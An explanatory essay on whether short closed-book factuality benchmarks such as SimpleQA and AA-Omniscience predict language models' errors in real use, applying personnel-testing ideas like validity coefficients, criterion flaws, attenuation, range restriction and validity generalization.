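# Whether Short Factuality Benchmarks Predict Errors in Real Use of Language Models

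## What short factuality tests measure, and what it would mean for them to predict errors

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state false things as fluently and confidently as true ones. Developers usually call these false statements hallucinations. One way to measure how prone a model is to them is a short-form factuality test, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) made up of brief questions. Each question has one answer that a grader, usually another model but sometimes a person, can check. Most such tests are closed-book, meaning the model answers from what it learned in training, without web search or documents to read.

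Short factuality tests are quick to run, and their results influence how models are judged. In OpenAI's addendum to the system card for GPT-5 (a system card is the safety document that accompanies a release), the only results under the heading on hallucination come from one short test, SimpleQA. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, gives another short test, AA-Omniscience, 15% of the weight in its overall index of model capability. Readers may naturally take such scores as a sign of how often a model will be wrong in real use, which means inferring from one kind of task to another. In the vocabulary of testing, the score is the predictor, and factual errors in real use are the criterion. Evidence is needed to establish whether the predictor tracks the criterion.

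### How SimpleQA works

OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024. It has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built. Paid human annotators wrote each question and its answer, and linked to a web page that supports the answer. Each question had to have a single indisputable answer. For example, annotators could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They had to specify the city or the company. The answer also had to stay the same over time, and the question had to be answerable by the end of 2023, so that models with different training dates would face the same task.

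Then came a step that matters a great deal for reading the scores. The annotator looked at answers to the draft question from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one of the four was wrong. For most of the work all four were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end OpenAI swapped one of them for the weaker GPT-3.5, which made the questions slightly easier and gave the test some signal on smaller models. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, went on to answer 61% of the finished questions wrongly. That figure is partly a product of the selection, because the annotators had discarded every question on which all four models avoided a mistake. (The questions were not hard for OpenAI's models alone: the models of its competitor Anthropic, which played no part in the selection, also got fewer than half right.)

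A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the question was kept only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites. Finally, a third annotator answered a random sample of 1,000 questions and matched the reference answer 94.4% of the time. Wei and colleagues read through the mismatches and found that about half were mistakes by the annotator or the grader, which left an estimated 3% of questions with a real fault. Google researchers later thought the problems serious enough to rebuild the benchmark as a set of 1,000 questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) presents this set as a correction of wrong labels, uneven topic coverage and near-duplicates.

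A ChatGPT model compares each response with a reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) illustrates the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A response is correct if it names him and contains nothing that contradicts that answer. It is incorrect if it names Virgil van Dijk instead, or if it names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too. Responses that decline to answer, by saying "I don't know" or advising the user to look it up, are called abstentions and are graded not attempted.

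The three grades give several summary measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and the error rate is the share that it answered wrongly. Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. These measures can rank models differently. GPT-4o had 38% right, 61% wrong and 1% not attempted, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 29% right, 36% wrong and 35% not attempted, yet their F-scores were close, at 38 and 35. Claude 3 Sonnet had the lowest error rate in the comparison, 19%, but it got under 6% right and did not attempt three questions out of four.

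Wei and colleagues restricted SimpleQA to short questions because long responses can contain dozens of claims and are hard to check. They did not present it as a measure of errors in general, and they wrote that whether skill at short factual answers correlates with skill at long ones "remains an open research question".

Some tests related to SimpleQA have different aims. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, for instance about what happens to someone who smashes a mirror. An answer of "I don't know" counts as truthful. PersonQA, which appears in OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025), consists of questions and publicly available facts about people.

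### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

Two small OpenAI models have similar accuracy on SimpleQA but very different error rates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI lists as its successor. o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. Its successor answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%.

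The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy than its successor, but its error rate is almost three times as high because it guessed nearly every time. Scoring by accuracy alone rewards this guessing. Among the questions each model attempted, o4-mini was right on 24 out of every 99 and its successor on 22 out of every 48, or 46%. The F-score reflects only part of the difference, at about 24 for o4-mini and 30 for its successor. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives a much larger gap, with scores of −51 and −4.

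(The last digits deserve little trust. In its earlier system card OpenAI had put o4-mini at 20% right and 79% wrong on the same benchmark.)

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers in its main score. The original version, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative publications, then filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. The questions are closer to professional work than SimpleQA's questions about awards and television series. One asks for the heating value of a certain type of coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The model gets no tools or context, and the instructions say that admitting ignorance is better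 than giving a wrong answer.

The grader chooses among four grades, since an answer can also be partially correct. If the reference answer is 24.8, then "25" is right as far as it goes but not at the required level of detail. Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partially correct, *i* for incorrect and *a* for abstentions. The three reported measures are then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

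$$\text{index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many right answers as wrong ones. A model that abstains on every question also scores zero, and Jackson and colleagues point out that it would have come fourth among the 36 models they tested. None of those models came close to abstaining on everything.

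The denominator of the third formula is easy to miss. It leaves out the correct answers, so the hallucination rate describes what a model does on the questions it fails to get right: how often it gives a wrong answer there when it could have given a partial one or none. To get the error rate over all questions, one multiplies by the share of questions in that remainder:

$$\text{error rate}=(1-\text{accuracy})\times\text{hallucination rate}$$

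GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The hallucination rate covers only the 61% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to about 49% of all the questions. The table shows the same conversion for xAI's Grok 4 and three Anthropic models. The figures for the two Fable models come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which ran them on the original question set in September 2026.

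| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (wrong, as a share of answers not fully correct) | Error rate (wrong, as a share of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 gave wrong answers to the same share of questions, although their hallucination rates were 26% and 64%. Fable 5 failed to answer far fewer questions correctly, but it usually guessed on those.

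OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also uses the term "hallucination rate", but equates it with errors as a share of all questions. By that definition, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA is 75%. Jackson and colleagues' formula would give 75 out of 76, or 99%, for o4-mini and 26 out of 78, or 33%, for gpt-5-thinking-mini. A hallucination rate is therefore nearly uninterpretable without its denominator, and comparing such rates across publishers is even less meaningful.

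In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the AA-Omniscience question set with a version of 3,000 questions, dropping those that had become too easy and those it had published. It warns against comparing scores between the two versions. The index is now called Net Score. At the start of November, the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place, with a Net Score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 was third with a Net Score of 46, though it had the highest accuracy, 68%. Subtracting its Net Score from its accuracy gives an error rate of 22%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, solving the formulas for Net Score and hallucination rate together gives an accuracy of about 59% and an error rate of about 5%. So among the strongest models, as with the two small OpenAI models, the one with more right answers also had several times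 as many wrong ones.

### What the tests leave out

All of these numbers describe a model that answers one short question from memory. Real users' conversations with a released system, which developers call production traffic, differ in several ways, most obviously in length. A long-form answer (a paragraph or more) may contain thirty factual claims. One can measure the share of claims that are false (claim-level error) or the share of responses that contain at least one false claim (response-level error), and the two rates differ greatly. If 2% of claims were false and errors were independent, a response with thirty claims would contain at least one error with probability 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

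A long answer also differs from a series of short ones. A SimpleQA question specifies the fact the model has to supply, but in an essay the model chooses most of the facts itself and can leave out a date it is unsure of without saying so. Long answers might therefore contain fewer errors than a test score suggests. But there is also evidence that they can be less reliable. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers correctly when asked for Einstein's date of birth but fails to give the same date in an account of his life.

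Many requests also come with documents. A user uploads a contract and wants a summary, or the system retrieves pages and writes a reply from them. An answer meant to rest on particular documents is called a grounded answer, and it can go wrong in different ways. The model may misread a clause, merge two sources or add something that none of them contains. In a summary, such an addition is a mistake even if it is true. These errors cannot occur in a closed-book test, because it contains no documents. They can occur in other benchmarks, such as Artificial Analysis's GDP.pdf, which has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents.

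Giving a model tools changes the task again. The first published SimpleQA comparison of OpenAI models excluded browsing, whereas OpenAI describes o3 and o4-mini as combining reasoning with web browsing, Python, file search and memory. A model with a search engine does not have to recall who won an award in 2010, but it can still make errors by searching for the wrong thing, using an inaccurate page, or answering from memory when it should have searched.

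That last possibility is the best reason to think closed-book scores might matter even here. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs background knowledge to search well, because it has to understand the acronyms and context in a request. They also argue that a model that misjudges its own knowledge will use tools when it does not need them and fail to use them when it does. This argument is plausible and implies some connection between the test and errors in use, but it does not establish how strong that connection is.

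### Level, rank and change

"Does the test predict errors?" can mean at least three things, and a test may do well on one and fail on another.

The question of *level* is whether the score predicts how often a model makes errors in use. A 26% error rate on SimpleQA does not mean that a quarter of a chatbot's everyday statements are false, because the benchmark's questions were filtered for difficulty. A fixed conversion from test errors to errors in use might still exist, but establishing one requires counting errors in production traffic, or in a fair sample of it, and stating whether the unit is the claim or the response. A hospital deciding whether staff should check every answer needs to know the level of error.

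A buyer choosing between two models only needs the test to predict *rank*, meaning that the model with the better score also makes fewer errors in use, whatever the exact numbers. Whether it does depends on which score the buyer uses. For example, o4-mini and its successor swap places when ranked by error rate instead of accuracy. The answer also depends on how far apart the models are. A test that reliably separates weak models from strong ones may be useless for ordering the top five, which are the ones most buyers compare.

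*Change* is the question of whether a difference in score, typically between two versions of a model, predicts a difference in real errors, and of what size. It differs from ranking two models because the developer may have worked, between versions, on exactly the behaviour that the test rewards. From o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by about two thirds while right answers fell slightly, so the whole improvement came from the newer model abstaining where the older one guessed. The SimpleQA result doesn't show whether the same training would cut errors by two thirds, by a little, or not at all in long answers or in a chatbot that can search.

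Some invented numbers show how predicting the level of error in real use, the ranking of models and the change from one model to the next can differ. Suppose three successive models have test error rates of 60%, 40% and 20%, and 3%, 2% and 1% of their claims in real use are false. The test error rates are far too high as estimates of the level, but they rank the models perfectly, and errors in use fall in proportion to test errors. If the last model's false-claim rate were 1.9% instead of 1%, the ranking would still be perfect, but halving the test error from 40% to 20% would reduce false claims only from 2% to 1.9%. If all three models had false-claim rates between 1.9% and 2.1%, in an order unrelated to their test scores, an estimate of 2% would be about right for each model, but the test would not help anyone choose between them.

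## How personnel testing judges whether a test predicts performance

An employer choosing among applicants is in much the same position as a buyer choosing among language models. The employer must choose before seeing the applicants do the job, and a test score helps only if it predicts how well they will do it. Psychologists have spent about a century working out how to check whether a test does this, and the mistakes they learned to avoid are easy to repeat with language models.

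### The validity coefficient

Suppose a company gives 200 applicants a clerical test, hires all of them, and counts the mistakes in each person's work over the next year. The test score is the predictor, and the number of mistakes is the criterion. If people with better scores make fewer mistakes, the test has criterion-related validity. The US government's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1978) define evidence of this validity as data showing that a procedure is "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of job performance". The test doesn't have to resemble the job. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) notes that an employer may have no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may still predict something the employer cares about.

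The usual summary is the validity coefficient, which is the correlation between predictor and criterion across everyone tested:

$$r=\frac{\text{covariance of }x\text{ and }y}{s_x\,s_y}$$

Here *x* is the test score, *y* is the criterion, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their mean. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship. With a coefficient of .50, people who score one standard deviation above the mean on the test will, on average, be half a standard deviation above the mean on the criterion.

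The same method applies to language models if each model is treated as an applicant. Each model has one pair of numbers, such as its error rate on SimpleQA (the predictor) and its error rate on real requests (the criterion). *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives the example of choosing a model to fill in tax forms because it has a high reasoning score. Justifying that choice requires evidence that the reasoning score correlates strongly with skill at tax forms. Testing a single model can't provide this evidence, however many questions it answers, because a correlation has to be calculated across several models that differ.

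A validity coefficient mainly measures how well a test ranks models. In the earlier example of three invented models, the false-claim rates of 3%, 2% and 1% fell in proportion to test errors, so the correlation is a perfect 1. It would also be 1 if every false-claim rate were ten times as high, so it doesn't show the level of error. If the last rate were 1.9% instead of 1%, almost the same as the second model's, the correlation would still be .90.

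Under the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations, evidence that justifies a pass mark may not be enough to justify ranking applicants by score. Likewise, a benchmark that only separates weak models from strong ones may not justify ranking models by score.

### Testing before or after hiring

The clerical study above is predictive because the company tests people first and measures their work later. In a concurrent study, it would test its present employees and compare their scores with their present performance. This is much faster, but the company has already selected these employees, and they have stayed and learned on the job. They also may not try as hard on a test that cannot affect them.

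*Problems and Techniques* (Thorndike, 1947) describes how the US Army Air Forces ran into these difficulties in the Second World War, when psychologists built tests for choosing pilots, navigators and bombardiers. They could try out a new test on men who had already entered preflight school, but those men knew that the test would not directly affect their future. Thorndike thought that low motivation might well have affected the scores, though no adequate study existed to show it. Testing men before assignment avoided this problem but took longer, and more of the men dropped out of the sample, so the psychologists had to test about 2,000 men to follow 1,000 into pilot training.

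Concurrent and predictive studies have tended to give similar results. Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues (1984) combined validation studies published in two leading journals from 1964 to 1982 and found roughly equal coefficients for the two designs. Coefficients were lower in predictive studies where the employer had also used the test to decide whom to hire.

A concurrent study of language models would compare current models' benchmark scores with their current errors. A predictive study would record the scores at release and count errors afterwards. Unlike an employee, a released model doesn't gain experience or lose motivation (although its developer may replace it with a new version under the same name), so some of the objections to concurrent studies are weaker here. The order still matters because an analyst who has already seen the errors may choose whichever of SimpleQA's several scores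 fits them best. Choosing the score before collecting the error data prevents this.

### The criterion problem

Choosing what to predict is often harder than writing the test. An early manual, *Procedures in employment psychology* (Bingham and Freyd, 1926), lists many possible signs of success at work, including output, mistakes, accidents, speed of promotion and length of service. It also mentions an investigation that researchers had to abandon because they had no sound criterion of success. Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, complained that psychologists insisted on validating tests but gave little systematic attention to constructing the criteria.

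Thorndike considered finding a measure of performance to compare the tests with the most fundamental problem of the wartime programme, and probably the most difficult. The Air Forces ultimately wanted a bombardier to hit his target in combat. Thorndike called this an ultimate criterion. Such criteria were almost never usable, because combat records were incomplete and inconsistent and came years after the test. The psychologists mostly had to use intermediate criteria, such as graduation from flying school, scores in gunnery practice and supervisors' ratings.

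An intermediate criterion can mislead badly if it isn't relevant to the ultimate one. Thorndike's example is a vocabulary test that predicts grades in gunnery school but is useless for picking good combat gunners. The correlation with grades would be real, and testing more men would confirm it, but the part of the grades that the test predicts has nothing to do with shooting.

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the American professional body for the field, classifies flaws in a criterion using a scheme adapted from Brogden and Taylor. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) describes a criterion as deficient when it omits part of what matters and contaminated when it includes something extraneous. A criterion can also give its elements the wrong weights. Contamination can occur when a supervisor learns that an employee had a top score on a reasoning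 test and then rates that employee's decisions. The rating may partly reflect the score, which would make the test seem to predict performance better than it does.

All of these faults can occur when someone counts a model's errors:

- A count of user complaints is deficient, because people complain only about errors they notice. So is a count of claims that a grader can check on the web, if it omits misreadings of a contract that the user uploaded.
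- Contamination occurs if the grader knows which model wrote each answer and expects the famous one to be right. It can also occur if the same grading model marks both the benchmark and the real conversations, since answers that it wrongly accepts in one place it may wrongly accept in the other. (This is separate from *data contamination*, the usual term for test questions turning up in a model's training data, which is a fault in the predictor.)
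- A count that treats a wrong release date for a film the same as a wrong dose of a drug has a weighting problem, at least for anyone interested in harm.

Differences between users also make chatbots hard to compare. The wartime flying schools failed students by differing standards. Thorndike points out that if good and bad scorers were spread randomly across schools, the differing standards only added noise. But if two schools used different training methods, nobody could separate the effect of the methods from that of the standards. Similarly, a chatbot popular with lawyers will get harder questions than one that mostly helps with homework, so their error rates in production traffic reflect both the models' reliability and the difficulty of the questions. Giving every model the same sample of real requests avoids this.

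Sometimes the criterion is no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking whether counting the dots in a drawing is a sign of rigidity by comparing it with a psychiatrist's rating of the patient. If the psychiatrist based that rating on the patient having straightened a desk blotter, it is hard to see why the rating should count for more than the dot counting. A correlation would show only that the two measures have something in common. The same applies to a study that correlates SimpleQA with a second factuality benchmark. The correlation may be useful evidence, particularly if the second benchmark uses long answers, but that benchmark is at best an intermediate criterion.

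### Unreliable measurements

Even a relevant criterion contains chance variation. Its reliability is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between the people or models measured. If someone repeats the measurement independently, the two sets of results should correlate at about that value. Unreliability in either the test or the criterion lowers the observed correlation, which is known as attenuation. Write $r_{xx}$ for the reliability of the test and $r_{yy}$ for that of the criterion:

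$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect might be for models. Suppose that 10% of a model's responses contain an error on average, and that models' true error rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If a researcher checks 200 responses from each model, chance alone gives each measured rate a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, since √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) ≈ 0.021. The reliability of the criterion, here the measured error rate, is the true variance divided by the total variance, or 4 / (4 + 4.5) = .47. A benchmark with thousands of questions is far more reliable, say .98. A true correlation of .60 would then appear as .60 × √(.98 × .47), or about .41. Checking 2,000 responses per model would raise the criterion's reliability to .90 and the expected correlation to .56.

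Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. If their true error rates had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point, the error count from 200 responses would have a reliability of about .05, and the same true correlation would appear as .14. A researcher could easily mistake this low correlation for evidence that the benchmark is worthless.

One can correct for attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. In hiring, psychologists usually do this only for the criterion. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, describes the aim as estimating how well the test predicts performance measured without error. The estimate still reflects the test's own measurement error, because the employer has to use the test as it is. In the example, .41 / √.47 gives .598, just under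 the true .60.

The correction assumes that chance errors in the test and the criterion are unrelated. If one faulty grader marks both, shared mistakes can raise the observed correlation, and the correction would then raise it further.

### Range restriction

A correlation also depends on how varied the sample is. Suppose that a test correlates .60 with performance among all applicants, and that the variance of performance is 1. Test scores then account for .36 of that variance (.60 squared), leaving .64 unexplained. In a sample where the standard deviation of test scores is half as large, but the test and the job are the same, a one-point difference in score still predicts the same difference in performance. The variance that test scores account for therefore falls to a quarter of its size, .09, while the unexplained variance remains .64. The correlation in this sample is √(.09 / .73), or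 about .35.

This is range restriction, and the standard correction for it reverses the calculation. Karl Pearson published the mathematics in 1903, and Thorndike sets out several cases. In his Case 2, selection acts directly on the test score, and the researcher knows the standard deviation of that score in both the population and the sample. Capital letters stand for the population and small letters for the restricted sample. The derivation assumes that the slope of the line relating performance to test score and the scatter around that line are the same in both groups.

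$$R\,\frac{S_y}{S_x}=r\,\frac{s_y}{s_x}\qquad\text{and}\qquad S_y^2\,(1-R^2)=s_y^2\,(1-r^2)$$

Solving the first equation for $S_y$, substituting the result into the second and writing $U=S_x/s_x$ gives

$$r^2U^2(1-R^2)=R^2(1-r^2)$$

and therefore

$$R=\frac{rU}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2U^2}}$$

In the example *U* is 2 and *r* is .351, so the formula gives .702 / 1.170, which recovers the original .60.

A test can look much less predictive when it is studied only in people who have already been selected. The Air Forces could measure this effect because they put an experimental group of 1,036 men into pilot training regardless of their test results. The pilot score, a weighted combination of several tests, correlated .64 with success in the whole group, but only .18 among the 136 men who would have met the strict entry standards used at the end of the war. The correlation for a coordination test fell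 from .40 to −.03. Anyone who could study only the 136 qualified men might have discarded a useful test, although Thorndike cautions that the exact values are unstable with so few men.

He also doubted that the assumptions always held. As the schools admitted only more capable men but stayed under pressure to fail a set proportion, reasons other than flying ability seemed to play a growing part in who failed. No formula based on the men who got in can correct for that. (Psychologists still disagree about how much correction ordinary hiring studies need, which affects the case for validity generalization, the claim that a test's validity carries over to new jobs without a new study in each.)

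Range restriction is likely whenever a comparison covers only the few leading models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in model evaluation, defines benchmark saturation partly as a reduced range among the models of interest. Whether to correct for range restriction depends on which models the figure is meant to cover. The Air Forces corrected their figures because they had to apply the tests to every candidate. Someone who wants to know how well the benchmark works across models in general would likewise use the corrected .60, but the uncorrected .35 is more relevant to a buyer who would only ever consider the top five models.

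### Indirect selection and mixed groups

Selection often acts on something other than the test under study. An employer may have hired by interview and only later given the staff a reasoning test. The range of test scores then narrows only so far as the interview and the test are correlated. If selection reduces the standard deviation of interview scores from 1 to *u*, and the interview and the test correlate at *q*, the standard deviation of test scores becomes

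$$\sqrt{1-q^2(1-u^2)}$$

If an employer hires the top half of applicants on normally distributed interview scores, the standard deviation of those scores among the people hired is about .60 of its value among all applicants (*u* = .60). If interview and test scores correlate at .50 (*q* = .50), the standard deviation of test scores falls only to about .92 of its original value. Sackett and colleagues show that such a small reduction is typical. Test scores keep at least 90% of their original standard deviation as long as the selection method and the test correlate at .50 or less and the employer hires more than a tenth of applicants.

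The validity coefficient therefore falls less. Suppose that the reasoning test correlates .60 with performance among all applicants, and that the interview correlates .50 with both the test and performance. Hiring the top half by interview lowers the test's coefficient to about .52, whereas hiring the top half by test score would lower it to .41.

Something similar may happen when developers decide which models to release. If they choose by coding ability, price and speed, the released models may vary almost as much in factual accuracy as all the models they trained. If they hold back every model that scores poorly on SimpleQA, they are selecting directly on the benchmark, and the range narrows much more.

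The opposite problem arises when a sample is more varied than the group of interest. By the same reasoning, doubling the standard deviation of test scores would raise a correlation of .60 to .83. Mixing distinct groups can even produce a correlation that exists in none of them. In a primary school, shoe size correlates with reading skill because older children have bigger feet and read better, but among children of the same age, shoe size would predict reading skill poorly.

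Combining old and new models in one study could lead to this mistake. Suppose that test scores and real errors are unrelated among the models of 2023, and also among those of 2026, but that the newer group is better on both measures by three within-group standard deviations. With equal numbers from each year, the overall correlation would be .69. This would correctly reflect that models improved on both measures, but it wouldn't help a buyer choose among the models of 2026.

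### How little a small sample shows

Corrections also cannot make up for having few cases. The usual way to put a confidence interval around a correlation starts by transforming it, because the uncertainty is lopsided when a correlation is far from zero:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad\text{standard error of }z=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With *r* = .50 and ten cases, *z* is .549 and its standard error is .378. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −.19 and 1.29. These convert back to a 95% interval for the correlation of −.19 to .86, which ranges from a slight negative relationship to a very strong positive one. The table shows how the interval narrows as cases are added.

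| Number of cases | 95% interval around an observed correlation of .50 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −.19 to .86 |
| 36 | .21 to .71 |
| 100 | .34 to .63 |
| 1,000 | .45 to .55 |

The wartime psychologists aimed for at least 1,000 men for each test they studied for a given role, while the first published AA-Omniscience results covered 36 models. Adding benchmark questions would not narrow these intervals much, because each model counts as one case and SimpleQA already scores each one fairly precisely.

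Correcting for range restriction can widen the interval further. An observed correlation of .35 across ten cases has an interval from −.36 to .80. If the population has twice the sample's standard deviation, the corrected estimate is .60, with an interval from −.61 to .94.

### Where models differ from applicants

Models are few, as the last table suggests, and less independent of one another than job applicants are. Some belong to the same family, such as o4-mini and its successor. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models, cites research that found systematically similar behaviour across models from different developers. The intervals in the table assume independent cases. If a study covers thirty models that form ten sets of near-identical models, its uncertainty will be closer to that of ten cases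 than of thirty.

A more serious difference is that developers can build a model knowing what is on the test. Freiesleben notes that test questions should be independent of whoever takes the test, and that this condition can fail for models because their training text may include the questions. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes how a published benchmark can end up in the training data of the next generation of models. The nearest equivalent in hiring would be a test whose answers had leaked to some applicants.

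Keeping the questions secret would only partly solve the problem, because a developer can still train the general behaviour that the score rewards, such as abstaining on short questions. A correlation found across earlier models can't show whether this training will also reduce errors in use, because those models were built before developers began training for that score.

Models are much easier to compare than employees because a researcher can send the same thousand requests to twenty models, while a company can't give twenty clerks the same year's work. The sample can also include weak models, since running an old model on the same requests costs little. Putting unqualified men through pilot training, by contrast, was an expensive wartime exception.

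Benchmark developers have made limited use of this advantage. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that about half of the articles discussed their benchmark's validity and that few used statistical tests. Ye and colleagues likewise observe that conventional benchmarking is not primarily concerned with predictive power beyond the tested task. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) calls for judging benchmarks of AI agents by their predictive validity and specifies an experiment to do so in industrial maintenance. The experiment has not yet been run, and the paper has no data linking rankings to outcomes in deployed systems, such as how often human operators override the agents.

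## Whether a validity result carries over from one setting to another

Suppose a researcher shows that SimpleQA scores track models' errors at one law firm. A hospital could not rely on that result without some reason to think it holds in hospitals too, and repeating the study in every setting would be expensive. Employers have had the same problem with hiring tests, and psychologists argued about it for much of the twentieth century. Some of the psychologists' best-known estimates came into dispute again in 2022.

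### One workplace at a time

From about 1925 into the 1970s, industrial–organizational psychologists generally believed in situational specificity, the theory that a test's validity depends on the particular workplace. *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology* (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011) traces this belief to studies of the same test for apparently identical jobs, which produced very different validity coefficients. Psychologists inferred that the jobs differed in subtle ways that no job analysis could detect. An employer that wanted to use a clerical test therefore had to run a new study on its own clerks, even if a similar firm had just run one.

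In 1977, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter proposed that most of the variation might instead be due to chance. Validation studies were usually small. If the true correlation is .20 everywhere and each study covers 75 people, chance alone gives the observed coefficients a standard deviation of about .11, so results anywhere from 0 to .40 would be unremarkable. Other artefacts (faults of the studies rather than real differences between jobs) would add to the spread. Some studies had less reliable criteria or more range restriction than others, and some contained arithmetic or typing errors.

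Repeated studies in the same workplace can test the two explanations against each other. If the workplace determines validity, their results should agree. *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods* (Schmidt, Law and colleagues, 1993) cites two investigations that checked this. Coefficients from a single setting varied about as much as coefficients from different settings usually do, and sampling error accounted for all of the variation.

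### The method on five small studies

Schmidt and Hunter's method estimates how much of the variation between studies is due to chance. Here are five invented studies of one clerical test.

| Company | Clerks tested | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | .40 |
| B | 60 | .00 |
| C | 80 | .30 |
| D | 100 | .10 |
| E | 120 | .25 |

The correlations at A, C and E are statistically significant at the 5% level, and the other two are not. Someone who just counted significant results would conclude that the test works at three companies and fails at two.

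The first step is to average the correlations, giving larger studies more weight:

$$\bar r=\frac{\sum N_i r_i}{\sum N_i}=\frac{80}{400}=.20$$

The second is to calculate how much the correlations vary around that average, with the same weights:

$$s_r^2=\frac{\sum N_i(r_i-\bar r)^2}{\sum N_i}=\frac{6.1}{400}=.0153$$

The third is to work out how much they would vary through sampling error alone, given an average study size of 80:

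$$s_e^2=\frac{(1-\bar r^2)^2}{\bar N-1}=\frac{.9216}{79}=.0117$$

Early analyses used each study's own correlation in this last formula, but Schmidt and colleagues explain why the average correlation works better. When the true correlation is .20, the formula understates the sampling variance by 23% for a study with an observed correlation of .40, but overstates it by only 9% for a study with an observed correlation of .00. These errors don't cancel, so the analyst attributes too little of the variation to chance.

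Subtracting expected from observed variance leaves .0036, so sampling error accounts for about three quarters of the variation. The square root of the remainder, .06, estimates the standard deviation of true validity across companies. This gives an 80% credibility interval of .20 ± 1.28 × .06, or .12 to .28. The interval estimates the range containing the true validities of the middle 80% of companies, unlike a confidence interval, which would describe uncertainty about the average. By this estimate the test's validity is above .12 in nine companies out of ten, and a psychologist would say that its validity generalizes.

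If supervisors' ratings have a reliability of .60, correcting for unreliability then raises the average from .20 to .26. If the standard deviation of test scores is 1.5 times as large among applicants as among the clerks studied, correcting for range restriction raises it again to .37. The two corrections therefore account for nearly half of the final figure, and most of that comes from the correction for range restriction.

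Five studies are too few for much confidence in the remainder of .0036. Even if the true correlation were .20 at every company, the correlations found in studies of these sizes would vary at least this much by chance about one time in six. Real differences between settings could also go unnoticed, because with so few studies, sampling error can seem to explain more variation than there is. Schmidt and colleagues describe a simulation with ten studies of 75 people each in which sampling error was the only source of variation. The ratio of expected to observed variance should ideally have been 1, but it averaged 1.25.

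### How much generalizes

DeGeest and Schmidt give a real example that resembles the invented one. Sixteen organisations studied a clerical test on samples of 30 to 323 people. Their correlations ranged from .02 to .39, and only half were statistically significant. Sampling error explained 98% of the variation in the correlations. After correction for measurement error, the average validity was .32, with a standard deviation of .01.

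Most results are less clear-cut. In the large database that Schmidt and colleagues reanalysed in 1993, artefacts accounted for an average of 70% of the variation, or 82% after they refined the method. They thought that artefacts they could not correct for might explain the rest. The claim that artefacts explain all the variation is much stronger than the claim that a test has some useful validity in nearly every workplace. By then, the weaker claim was already widely accepted.

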